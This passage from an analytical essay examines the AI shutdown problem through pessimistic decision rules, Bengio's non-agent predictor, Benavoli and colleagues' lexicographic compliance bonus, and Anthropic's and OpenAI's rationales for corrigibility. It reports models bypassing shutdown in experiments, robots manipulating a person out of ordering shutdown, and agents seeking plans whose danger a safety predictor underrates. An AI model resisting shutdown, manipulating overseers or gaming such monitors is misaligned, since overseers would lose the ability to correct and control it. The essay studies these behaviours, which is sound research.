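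The main weakness of pessimism is that nearly every plan is disastrous under some hypothesis. If the chosen share is too high, the robot can do nothing without its mentor. If the share is 85%, the robot considers only the hypothesis that the floor is sound and values the shortcut at 10, which is more reckless than averaging. Pessimism may also favour staying on over being switched off, for example if there is a plausible hypothesis under which a robot switched off on the stairs will fall on somebody.

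### A predictor with no goals of its own

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose using uncertainty in a system that is not an agent. Their "Scientist AI" would form theories to explain what it observes and answer questions by weighing those theories. It would have no objective in the world that a shutdown could obstruct, so the question of deference would not arise for the system itself.

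The predictor could still make other systems safer by estimating, before an agent acts, the probability that the action causes harm. A separate rule would block the action if that probability exceeded a limit. In the example of the new floor, the probability of falling down the shaft is 1%, so a limit of 0.1% would block the shortcut, however much better hot coffee is than lukewarm. Uncertainty here affects only which actions the agent may take, whereas in an assistance game it helps determine what the machine is trying to achieve.

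The designers still need to define harm, which is easier than describing everything people value but isn't trivial, as the patient who wants ibuprofen for one evening shows. If the agent gains from getting plans approved, it also has a reason to look for plans whose danger the predictor underestimates, just as language models in training found answers that every member of an ensemble overrated. The proposal therefore depends on how accurate the predictor's estimates remain when a capable agent is searching for errors in them. It also depends on nobody turning the predictor into an agent by asking it what to do and following its answers.

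### Uncertainty, incomplete preferences and strict priority together

In December 2025, Benavoli and colleagues argued that safety requires uncertainty about what people want, a way to represent incomplete preferences, and "non-Archimedean" utilities. With ordinary numbers, enough small amounts always add up to more than any large one. Non-Archimedean utilities don't follow this rule, so no number of delivered coffees can outweigh one ignored shutdown order.

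In their model of shutdown, the robot's utility is the value of its task plus a bonus γ for obeying the person's instruction to shut down or stay on. Thorstad makes a similar point about his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but prefers to drop it once told to. A machine can therefore obey because it values obeying, whatever its other objectives are and however certain it is about them.

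If the best and worst results of a task differ by 10, a bonus of 11 for complying with a shutdown instruction is enough to outweigh the task. With three tasks still to do, the bonus has to exceed 30, and with no limit on the number of tasks, no finite bonus is always enough. An infinite bonus would make the robot useless, because infinity plus 1 equals infinity plus 2, so it would score a good cup of coffee the same as a bad one. Benavoli and colleagues therefore use a lexicographic ordering, in which the robot first compares its options by whether they comply with the shutdown instruction and considers the task only to break ties.

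This solves the problem as they state it, but it doesn't show that all three ingredients are necessary:

- The shutdown result makes no use of uncertainty. A robot that was certain of everything would obey the order too. Uncertainty matters in their other model, where the robot decides whether to consult a person about a task.
- The incomplete preferences belong to the person, whereas Thornley's belong to the agent. A robot that wrongly treats her preferences as complete will think her error-prone, but if it is uncertain, it may still defer to her.
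- Strict priority is necessary only if the value at stake has no upper limit. If tasks worth 10 each arrive every round and the robot discounts each round of delay by a factor of 0.9, all its future tasks together are worth at most 100. A bonus of 101 would then be enough.

Strict priority also has a drawback that a finite bonus avoids. Suppose the robot is 99.999% sure that nobody has told it to stop, and could become slightly surer by checking again. Since compliance comes first, any increase in that probability outweighs any amount of coffee, so the robot keeps checking. Benavoli and colleagues recognise a similar difficulty with a strict rule against killing, which might stop a robot from ever driving a car. They consider shutdown easier because the order is clear and engineers can prepare for the consequences, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot. However, even a clear order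 can fail to reach the robot, so the robot would still have a reason to keep checking.

A more serious gap is that the colleague's instruction is fixed before the robot acts, so the robot in the model can block or cause a shutdown but cannot influence what she says. Suppose it could talk her out of saying "shut down". It would obey and get the bonus whether or not she said it, but if she said nothing it would also get 6 for the coffee, so it would talk her out of it. Thornley's statement of the shutdown problem rules out such manipulation. Benavoli and colleagues leave decisions over time for later work, and mention that an agent might accept a loss now to manipulate the button later.

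They also doubt that a robot would learn the right order of priority from examples of people's choices. If the examples don't record what command the person had given, the robot learns to prefer stopping or staying on, whichever is more common. They would rather build the priority in and let the robot learn only the value of tasks, but do not yet know how to implement this.

### Why developers ask models to accept correction

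Developers of language models now publish reasons for accepting correction, and most of these do not require the model to be uncertain about its objectives. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model not to undermine legitimate human oversight of AI during the current period of development. Claude may disagree, and may refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, but it should not lie, sabotage work or escape to prevent its own correction or shutdown.

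One of Anthropic's reasons for giving priority to safety is that training is imperfect, so a model may have harmful values or mistaken views without knowing it. Suppose a developer thinks that a model has good values with probability 0.95. Accepting correction loses 1 if its values are good and prevents a loss of 100 if they are bad. The expected gain is 0.05 × 100 = 5 and the expected loss is 0.95 × 1 = 0.95, so the developer should want the model to accept correction. This calculation uses the developer's uncertainty. A model that was sure its values were good would expect a loss of 1 and no gain, so Anthropic says that the priority on safety should not depend on Claude's doubts about its own judgement.

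Anthropic also argues from trust. Claude might be right that resisting would do good, and might even have strong evidence for it, but people do not have that evidence and cannot yet verify a model's motives. This argument applies even to a model with good values, but it would no longer hold if people could check those values. Anthropic further argues that current laws and norms make it responsible for training and overseeing Claude. This argument is about authority and does not depend on the possibility that the model's values are wrong.

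The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec tells models not to adopt goals of their own, including self-preservation and avoiding shutdown. It lists the risk that a model may pursue the wrong objective because it is misaligned or misunderstood the task. Misalignment is an error in the model's values, while a misunderstanding is closer to the shopping assistant's mistake about apples. The document also lists errors in carrying out a task the model has understood, which would be a reason for oversight even if the model's values were perfect. Like Anthropic's appeal to law, OpenAI's principle that humanity should control how AI behaves is a claim about who should decide.

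Publishing a reason does not ensure that a model acts on it. Thorstad describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models mathematics problems and warned them that asking for the next one would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all released in 2025, bypassed the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the user's message told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that explaining how to comply eliminated the resistance in the three models they tested. Clear instructions were often enough to prevent resistance, without changing the models' beliefs about their objectives. But Benavoli and colleagues point out that most models resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt, which normally takes precedence over the user's message.
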